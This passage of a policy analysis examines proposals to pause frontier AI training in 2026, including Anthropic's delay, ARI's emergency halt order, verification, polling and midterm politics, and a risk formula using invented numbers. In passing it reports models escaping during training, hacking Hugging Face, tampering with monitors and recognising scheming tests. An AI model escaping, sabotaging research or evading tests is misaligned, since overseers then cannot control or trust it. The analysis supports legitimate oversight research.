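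On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. It would begin in January at the earliest instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

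Anthropic used the simplest technical means of pausing by not starting a large training run. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, so other companies had no trigger to copy. Anthropic set an earliest restart date and two broad aims, better security and better alignment, and would itself decide when it had met them. Evaluators embedded at the company had begun work by then and could in principle confirm that no large run was under way. The safety benefit may be small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

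Amodei's second essay also set out five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. The table lists them as Parekh describes them, along with the part of the capacity to pause that each would provide.

| Principle | Legal requirement | Part of pause capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use; disclosure of serious incidents | Information for a trigger |
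| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed third parties, with power to block releases and internal training | Authority |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Verification |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next | A short pause with a fixed end |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment above set capability levels without matching gains in safety and security | Trigger and restart rule |

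The proposed legal wait is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic adopted voluntarily. For a company that finishes a new model every 90 days, the legal wait would slow progress by up to 40% to 50%, compared with at most 13% for Anthropic's.

Amodei still rejected pausing AI development, but an authority that can block a training run can pause at least one company, and it could use the capability levels to stop several at once. His position is consistent if he opposes a general halt but accepts targeted ones. The principles omit only the technical means of stopping, which a law could add by requiring something like Control Room.

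The next table compares the year's main events. None of them gave an outsider the power to order a stop.

| Event | Authority | Trigger | Technical means | Verification | Restart rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The company | Break-in; signs of critical hacking ability | Halting jobs individually | No outside confirmation announced | New security rules; unspecified evidence of alignment |
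| OpenAI, September | The company | Escape during a training run | Automatic stop failed; manual stop worked | Company's own report | Fix confirmed and system attacked again |
| Control Room | OpenAI's staff and monitors | Alerts | Stop within 35 seconds | Internal job tracking | Left to the company |
| Amodei's September plan | Agreement among companies, with government help | None named | None named | Embedded evaluators | None named |
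| Anthropic, November | The company | None; a precaution | Not starting the run | Possible through embedded evaluators | January at the earliest |

### ARI's emergency order, step by step

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation contains a detailed proposal for giving outsiders this power. ARI would use it when a danger arose that existing standards had not anticipated. The procedure would work as follows:

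1. Evidence reaches the government, for example from a federal examiner. Examiners must immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the standards nor the developer's framework covers.
2. A senior official issues the order, with advice from technical experts. Congress would specify in the statute which offices hold this power. The order can halt training, internal use or release, require particular safeguards, or recall a model already in service.
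3. The order takes effect immediately. It lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.
4. Once the government has asked, the order stays in force while the court considers the case on a fast schedule. If the court hasn't ruled within a fixed period, the order lapses.
5. The court can uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That ruling is open to appeal.

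Suppose an official halts a training run at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Government lawyers have until 6 p.m. on Monday to file, so they need to prepare most of their case over the weekend. If they miss the deadline, the company can restart the run even if nobody has fixed the problem.

In US administrative law, "substantial evidence" means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which is less than showing that the conclusion is probably true. If ARI intends the usual meaning, the government would not have to prove that a disaster was likely. The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle, because a model that tampered with its monitors during training might do no damage until months after release. As with licensing, officials would find a decision based on suspected scheming harder to defend in court than one based on hacking.

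ARI expects the government to use the order rarely, because each developer would have to state in its framework, in advance, when it will stop training or deployment. If the regulator and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the work would stop until they resolved the dispute. The developer would therefore bear the burden of delay, whereas under the 72-hour limit it falls on the government.

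### The race with China

President Trump gave the most common objection in late September. According to Condon, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and intended to stay ahead.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, Parekh reports. If Chinese companies kept working at full speed, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, and a one-year pause would eliminate it. He therefore wants tighter export controls on China alongside a slowdown, to preserve the lead.

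The objection applies much less to the capacity to pause than to a pause itself. A president who thought the lead was too small could choose not to use the power. The capacity would also help in negotiations, because a government that can't stop its own companies can't credibly offer to do so in exchange for a Chinese halt. But once the power existed, every frightening incident would create pressure to use it, whatever China was doing.

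The same week Trump rejected brakes on AI, he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The two countries also took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each government recognise an event that should trigger a pause, but it doesn't commit either government to pausing.

### Verifying an international pause

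A joint pause would need verification, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Each country also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. Embedded foreign evaluators would be roughly equivalent, but they would see far more valuable secrets than an inspector who counted missiles at a gate.

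Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment about the pace of development. Within one country, the same evaluators could visit every frontier company and check its training records. Amodei admits that verifying compliance would be difficult in agreements with authoritarian states. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

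Inspectors could begin with the hardware, since large data centres use too much electricity to hide easily and governments could declare how many advanced chips each one holds. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August, is especially hard to identify because the model spends much of the run generating answers, just as it does for customers.

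An agreement to shut down whole data centres would be easier to check than one that banned only training, but it would cut off hospitals and businesses that use existing models. Governments could instead let inspectors see records of computing jobs, or limit the data connections between groups of chips so that the groups could serve customers but not easily train a very large model together. Both methods would need testing before anyone relied on them for a long pause, and neither would reliably detect a site that a government had not declared.

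### Abuse of the power by government

A government could use a halt order to punish a company it disliked or to help a favoured competitor. ARI's safeguards would make this harder than it is now. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's newest models lasted 18 days without a court ruling. Under ARI's procedure the government would have had to go to court within three days, with evidence of severe harm.

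The safeguards would depend heavily on details that Congress still had to settle, such as the "fixed period" for a ruling. If Congress set it at 60 days, an official with a weak case could block a company's most important release for two months just by filing a petition. Judges may also defer to the government when it cites classified evidence about national security. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which limits how long a badly designed power could last. But the new procedure would not by itself repeal the export-control powers that the department used in June, so an administration might use those powers instead because they have fewer checks.

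### A rush when the pause ends

Some critics think companies would keep buying chips and finding better training methods during a pause, then use everything at once when it ended. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every six months and it normally trains a larger model after each doubling. If it pauses for a year, its next model could use four times as much computation as its last, in one jump instead of two. Researchers would lose the chance to find problems in the intermediate model.

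Financial commitments add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A company with commitments of that size has a strong reason to use its chips as soon as it can. A moratorium on new data centres would limit the build-up but would not provide a way to stop a training run in an existing one. Investors may be more patient than this suggests. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its November measures, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

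A good restart rule could reduce the jump when development resumes. OpenAI kept training smaller models in August while its largest run was on hold, so researchers could test safeguards at a scale where failure would do less damage. A law could require companies to return to full scale in steps and run tests after each one. Amodei's fifth principle would tie the restart to gains in safety rather than to a date. These rules can't control a rival that never paused, and a company that has fallen behind has the most reason to rush.

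### What leaders supported in September

The leaders of rival companies responded to Amodei's first essay unusually quickly and warmly. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare agreement on something so important, but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development. The table separates what people said about slowing down from any binding measure they supported. It draws on Rosenbacke and colleagues, Parekh, Condon and TechSpot, and the entry for lawmakers comes from Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026).

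| Who | On slowing down | On a binding measure |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Asked governments to require embedded evaluators; in November, a power to block training |
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, and had discussed a joint pause | Promised evaluators voluntarily |
| Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | No commitment in that reply |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Right direction, details unsettled | No commitment in that reply |
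| Huang, Nvidia | Disagreed | Said labs that can't control their systems should shut down |
| Trump | Refused to apply brakes | Planned no crackdown; agreed to coordinate with China |
| Some lawmakers | Wanted more than pacing | Called for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence |

In their replies, the company leaders supported slowing down if others did too, but none agreed to obey an outsider's order to stop a training run. Olson's theory gives them a reason to want a binding rule, since they are a small group and each says their company can't slow down alone. But such a rule would remain after the month's alarm had passed and might stop a company while it was ahead, which may explain why agreement came so much faster than proposals for a law.

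In Congress, the lawmakers who went further than Amodei mostly asked for measures other than the capacity to pause development. Liability, which Hawley also favoured at the Senate hearing, makes a company pay after harm occurs. A ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and it would leave officials without guidance on dangerous models that fell short of superintelligence.

People who wanted more regulation also opposed letting companies set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to trusting the head of the company that was winning the race. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf's argument works just as well for someone who cares mainly about corporate power, and it supports a stop controlled by somebody outside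 the industry.

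## How support for the five measures compares

Few organisations outside the AI safety world have taken a public position on any of the five measures. The table compares six groups and leaves out advocacy groups that work mainly on AI safety, because their campaigning is not in doubt. Campaigning means spending money or sustained effort on a measure, and approval means a public statement in its favour. Endorsing a whole bill doesn't count as supporting every clause, and a letter that staff signed in a personal capacity doesn't count as their organisation's support. For the public, approval means majority support in a national poll on something close to the measure.

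| Group | Oversight of internal use | Tests for scheming | Limits on automated research | Licensing | Pause capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-liberties and ethics groups | Approval | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| Unions | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| AI companies | Campaigning (Anthropic); opposition (TechNet) | Campaigning (Anthropic); approval (OpenAI) | Campaigning (Anthropic) | Campaigning (Anthropic); opposition (OpenAI) | Campaigning (Anthropic) |
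| Other businesses | Opposition | Silence | Silence | Silence | Opposition |
| Security agencies | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| General public | Not asked | Approval | Not asked | Not asked | Approval |

Anthropic is the only organization listed as campaigning for any of the five measures, and it does so mainly out of concern about loss of control. So the claim that only people worried about catastrophe campaign for these measures was still largely right at the end of 2026.

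Few organised groups oppose the measures either. Of the 25 entries for these groups, 17 record silence and four include opposition, all from companies or business associations. Groups may be silent for different reasons. US law restricts how federal agencies use public money to lobby Congress, so an agency that wanted a licensing law might never say so in public. Unions are free to lobby, and some put money into AI politics in 2026, but not for any of these five measures.

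### What the polls asked

The best recent poll comes from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

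*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The race with China therefore seems to matter less to voters than to the politicians who cite it as a reason not to slow down.

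The communications firm Bryson Gillette also surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Opposing companies' plans is close to wanting a legal ban, though not quite the same.

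The most recent polls to ask directly about a pause date from April 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. YouGov told Americans about the letter and found that 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The research group Rethink Priorities included a neutral option in its poll that month and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The 18-point gap in support shows how much the result depends on how the question is asked. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of adults wanted independent experts to run safety tests on AI systems, though Gallup did not ask specifically about tests for scheming.

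Most of these questions made it easy to agree because they didn't mention a drawback, such as a smaller lead over China. The word "safety" is also vague. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 76% prioritized safety in AI and 12% prioritized innovation. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about scheming could both have chosen safety.

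The timing may have raised some of the numbers, because pollsters did much of this work in the same weeks that Anthropic's staff and chief executive were warning about disaster. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported another poll, published in mid-September, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure later that month was 64%, but the two polls covered different populations, so the difference is not good evidence of a rise.

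### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3, 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls AI a "newly prominent issue" and attributes this to concerns about jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. A voter could have all three concerns without having thought about loss of control.

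Polls on how much AI influenced votes seem to contradict each other. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political groups working on AI, reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in his post-election poll, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

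The NBC and Cygnal figures can both be right. NBC seems to have let voters rate AI by itself, so one person could call ten issues major factors, while Cygnal seems to have asked for the single most important issue. NBC's wording also included data centres, which raise concerns about electricity prices and land use. Cygnal's figure is the better guide to whether a politician would lose votes by ignoring AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey consistent with Cygnal's figure, in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

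Even 1% of voters could matter in a close race. In a House district where 300,000 people vote, that is 3,000 people. But they would all have to lean the same way, and most would have to care about dangerous models rather than a building site near their homes.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for the AI news site Transformer, concluded that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI more weight, attributing the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. The two accounts are closer than they look, because Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) wrote a few days later, in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, that AI had probably touched on issues that did determine votes, such as the economy and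 corruption.

The local ballot measures are the clearest case of people acting on a view about AI. Mills reports that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races also ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

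Opponents of data centres are a real constituency, judging by their votes and effort, but they want fewer data centres rather than the power to inspect or stop a model. They complained about electricity bills, water use, environmental damage and buildings they didn't think they needed.

### The record of the AI campaign groups

Super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, according to Gage. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. Groups that wanted stronger rules or opposed the AI industry's influence spent $44.4 million of the total, and groups backed by technology investors spent $27.9 million. The table uses Gage's account of who paid and what happened.

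| Groups | Main backers | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | One federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
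| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make money from the AI industry a political liability | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Public First is the group most closely connected to the five measures, and its money came largely from people who worry about catastrophe. Its spokesman, Brad Carson, is also the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026), he asked Congress for mandatory reports of incidents during internal training and testing, guaranteed access for auditors, and binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations. This campaign for internal oversight is organised and well funded, but it doesn't widen the range of people who want that oversight.

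The results are weak evidence of whether voters rewarded this position. Public First supported candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. We would expect the same pattern in a strongly Democratic year if voters had paid no attention to AI safety. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will take a seat in the House.

The record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also looks better than it is. Ten of their targets lost, not the 11 that Gage counts, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effects of the money are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, gives another reason to distrust such tallies. The main cryptocurrency super PAC won all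 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The teachers' unions' money is the best sign that organised labour will pay for AI politics. It went to a group that thinks the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Ethics groups spent nothing on candidates. Young union members in Michigan had similar but more personal worries. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, told the panel Mills covered that these members were afraid of losing careers they were just starting.

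Leading the Future's biggest defeat was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican senator Darline Graham. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had attacked her as "Data Center Darline" and accused her of neglecting living costs.

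Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. That figure means little without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Its more useful finding is that the two parties' lawmakers held similar views, on average, on AI safety and regulation, and differed clearly only on data centres. Voters who cared about safety would often have had no obvious party to choose, and in the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

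Hashim argues that members of Congress, who had feared the industry's super PACs, will fear them less after November, regardless of what voters thought. Weaker opposition could help a bill pass even if it gained no new supporters, although Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

### Why some measures have more outside support

Oversight of internal use has gained the most support from outside the AI safety world. Control over releases comes second if the Trump administration's restrictions are counted along with groups' statements. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group with members from both parties, called in November for a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before deployment. Limits on automated research have the least support.

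Support may differ because people accept rules that expose information more readily than rules that forbid something. This explanation fits the state laws and the Brennan Center's interest in what companies do out of public view. It fits business groups less well, since the California Chamber of Commerce objected even to confidential reports on internal use. It doesn't fit the public at all, because voters in dozens of places restricted data centres or banned them outright. Hashim relays a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity.

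Visible incidents explain more of the difference in support. Outside groups took up internal oversight after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the administration began controlling releases after Mythos showed how well a model could hack. Automated research has had no victim. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up is hard to picture, and many people would consider it good news. But an incident mainly increases support for measures against the harm it revealed. Both of these incidents involved hacking, so they added much less support for testing whether a model sabotages its developer's research.

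All five measures burden a few large companies, so the number of companies affected can't explain why some measures have more support. The size of the burden may matter, but the measures differ more in whether they benefit a particular group. Neighbours of a planned data centre know exactly what they would gain from a ban. Code-hosting companies have a similarly definite interest in containment, as do security agencies in early access. Nobody gains in the same way from a slower research loop, except perhaps a company that is falling behind. However, the measures with clear beneficiaries also tend to be the ones linked to a visible incident, and five measures are too few to separate the two effects.

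Support for pause capacity is harder to classify. No outside group campaigns for it, yet politicians who dislike the idea of a pause have supported a version of it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a House bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into their systems. Moran also insists that the country needs AI to flourish. A kill switch has few drawbacks until somebody uses it, and voters can understand it without an explanation of scheming. But it provides only the technical means of stopping a system and doesn't settle who could order a stop or when.

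### The September alarm in Congress

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

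Lieu promoted his kill switch bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. The Republican leaders of Congress showed no sign of urgency. The only AI-related bill that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to the House floor concerned data centres, and the House had four days of work left before the election. Not every Democrat was alarmed. The senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people who made them.

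Interest lasted beyond the first two weeks. After the Senate hearing on rogue agents at the end of the month, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The White House put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force. Democrats wrote so many competing bills that agreeing on one became difficult.

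In December, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the proposed FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, argued that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters had backed (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. That law would include two of the five measures if the testing covered scheming. But it would need President Trump's signature, and Hashim made the forecast the morning after the election, when hopes were high.

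Plans for the new Congress suggest that attention has spread to other subjects. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects living costs, civil liberties, corruption and national security to drive investigations. WilmerHale expects questions about how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards, which would leave out the months of internal use in between. The running list of lawmakers' stated plans in Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) includes a late-November entry in which Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promises a thorough investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department over alleged corruption.

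Democrats also have an electoral reason to choose other parts of AI policy. Irwin and colleagues argue that the party has to pass measures that change how voters feel in their daily lives before 2028. Lower electricity bills would do that, but a test that caught a scheming model before it did any harm would not, for the same reason that voters gave presidents no credit for flood defences.

The alarm mostly drew temporary attention. It gave existing bills more publicity and won over a few politicians, including Guthrie, but no union, business association or civil-liberties group began campaigning for any of the five measures because of it. Some of the most committed lawmakers, such as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had introduced their bill a year before the alarm. Guthrie will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control in January.

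The select committee may be the most likely way for the alarm to have a lasting effect. Most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance of being created, although Jeffries had not decided. Even the Democrat who dismissed Coxon's warning wanted one, so that other lawmakers' staff wouldn't have to learn the subject. A committee would employ people to follow AI after news coverage had faded, and they could come to defend the committee's oversight much as Wilson's regulators defended their agencies' rules.

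## How much risk reduction depends on these measures

The shortage of campaigners for the five measures would matter little if rules with wide support would prevent most AI catastrophes anyway. Forecasters have estimated how long particular rules would delay dangerous AI, but a delay isn't a share of the total reduction in risk. One way to estimate that share is to judge where the risk comes from and how much of it each measure would remove.

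### A formula for dependence

Suppose that catastrophe can arrive by several pathways, such as a terrorist misusing a public model or a model escaping control inside the company that built it. Let sᵢ be the share of the total risk on pathway i, and let eᵢⱼ be the fraction of that share that measure j removes. Then:

total reduction = Σᵢ sᵢ × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − eᵢⱼ)]

Each measure leaves a fraction 1 − eᵢⱼ of the risk on a pathway. Π means multiplying these fractions together for all the measures, and Σ means adding up the results for all the pathways. If two measures each remove half of a risk, together they remove three quarters of it, because the second acts only on what the first left.

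Dependence is the share of the total reduction that disappears when the catastrophe-specific measures are missing:

dependence = (reduction with all measures − reduction with broadly supported measures only) ÷ reduction with all measures

The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the calculation works. The broadly supported group might include cybersecurity rules, incident reporting and liability, while the catastrophe-specific group contains the five measures. Each group counts as a single measure to keep the sums short.

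| Pathway (invented numbers) | Share of risk | Removed by broadly supported measures | Removed by catastrophe-specific measures | Removed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of released models | 35% | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
| Theft of models | 15% | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
| Loss of control in internal use | 30% | 5% | 35% | 38.3% |
| Loss of control after release | 20% | 15% | 25% | 36.3% |

On the internal pathway, the broadly supported measures leave 95% of the risk. The catastrophe-specific measures remove 35% of that, which leaves about 62%. Across all four pathways, the two groups together remove 35.5% of the total risk, and the broadly supported measures alone remove 19.5%. The remaining 16 percentage points, about 45% of the total reduction, depend on the catastrophe-specific measures.

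By the same method, losing the broadly supported measures instead would eliminate about 49% of the reduction. The two percentages don't add up to 100 because both groups would prevent some of the same harm.

The answer depends heavily on how much of the risk comes from each source. In the next table, every measure is as effective as before, but 25 points of risk shift between internal loss of control and misuse.

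| Assumption (invented numbers) | Misuse | Internal loss of control | Total reduction | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 35% | 30% | 35.5% | 45% |
| More misuse | 60% | 5% | 34.3% | 25% |
| More internal loss of control | 10% | 55% | 36.7% | 64% |

The total reduction barely changes, but dependence more than doubles between the second row and the third. So two people who agree about how well every measure works could still disagree about whether the five measures are a useful extra or the main defence.

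Dependence also varies with how well the measures work. If the catastrophe-specific measures were half as effective as in the original example, perhaps because models could distinguish tests from real use, dependence would fall to about 29%.

Dependence is a ratio, so a legislator also needs to know the total risk to judge whether a measure is worth its cost. In the original example, the catastrophe-specific measures remove an extra 16% of the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, that reduction is 1.6 percentage points, which would justify a very large expense. If the chance is one in 10,000, the reduction is only 1.6 in 100,000.

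### What the formula leaves out

Some measures reduce risk only in combination. For example, a good test that reveals a scheming model during training would remove no risk if nobody had the authority to stop the run, and an official with that authority would remove none without a test to act on. Together, the two measures might remove 35% of the internal risk. An analyst who assessed each one without the other would enter two zeros in the formula and miss this reduction. An analyst who assessed each with the other already in place would enter 35% twice and overstate the combined reduction as 58%.

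A halt agreed between rivals has the same structure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement that combines limits on large training runs and dangerous AI research with verification. Neither the limits nor the verification would achieve much alone.

A safety plan is less likely to work the more conditions it requires. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and argues that the plan fails if any of them doesn't hold. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight would hold is 43%. The essay recommends plans in which any one of several successes would be enough.

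Multiplying the fractions also assumes that measures fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this assumption for technical safety methods, which developers increasingly stack in layers because no single method is reliable. Two safeguards that each catch half of all dangerous behaviour will together catch 75% if their failures are unrelated, but only 50% if both miss the same half. Tests for scheming are especially prone to failing together, since a model that recognised one test might recognise them all.

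The four pathways are also incomplete. Google DeepMind researchers Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) divide severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and the example has no row for the last two. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes a future in which a few people use AI to take control of a democratic country. Oversight of internal use might help prevent that, but a badly run licensing system might make it more likely, in which case its e on that pathway would be negative.

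If foreign developers outside the law's reach accounted for a third of the risk on a pathway, a measure that removed 35% of the risk at home would remove only about 23% of the total. The e values are also smaller if companies would do much of the same work without a law, as OpenAI did when it built its shutdown system.

### How much delay some of the measures would buy

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has estimated what Anthropic's November announcements would achieve. Lifland (2026) reported the results the day after the announcements, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group's model gives dates for two milestones: an AI system as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate AI research, and a system that could do nearly all white-collar work.

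| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using a new model for research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The estimate for the shorter wait assumes that Anthropic keeps waiting throughout the period of rapid progress. Both estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

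Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining does much less. The median estimated delay is two to three days, only about 5–7% of the postponement, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is probably short because Anthropic's other research continues during the postponement. The training run can then use what the researchers learned, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

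Estimating how much a delay reduces risk also requires an assumption about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Suppose the work needs two more years than the current schedule allows, and each extra month removes an equal share of the risk. A delay of 3.5–5 months would then remove 15–21% of the risk. If the work needs five extra years instead of two, the same delay would remove only 6–8%. If only a full solution helps, the delay might remove almost none of the risk.

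People who support slowing down AI development disagree about how much risk reduction depends on it. Amodei thinks developers and governments can change the size of the risk, and rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice. Lifland agrees that choices matter but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. American companies are nowhere near that far ahead of Chinese ones, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the 80,000 Hours podcast *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said researchers could probably solve alignment with enough time, but won't have that time on the current path.

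On that view, the value of a measure depends on how much political will exists elsewhere. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, contrasts a global pause, ideally lasting decades, with a continuing race. In a race, careful companies have only as much time as their lead over careless ones, perhaps two or six months. Alexander would have them use it at the last moment, when they could use very advanced models for safety research. A month of delay just before superintelligence might therefore be worth more than a month now, and a model that counts only days of delay can't show the difference.

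The group's estimates describe how long a rule would delay the automation of AI research. Someone who thinks that milestone is decades away, or wouldn't be dangerous, has little use for a forecast of a two-month delay. The group also campaigns for a much longer slowdown, so it has some reason to find modest measures inadequate. But it welcomed the waiting periods as helpful, and its published figures made Anthropic's main concession look small without dismissing the other one.

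### The case that weak support reflects weak evidence

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for the missing campaigners, which is that the evidence for these measures is too poor to convince most people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people reorganised their work around them. A better model doesn't change much until somebody builds a product with it and organisations learn to use that product. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, caution slows this down further.

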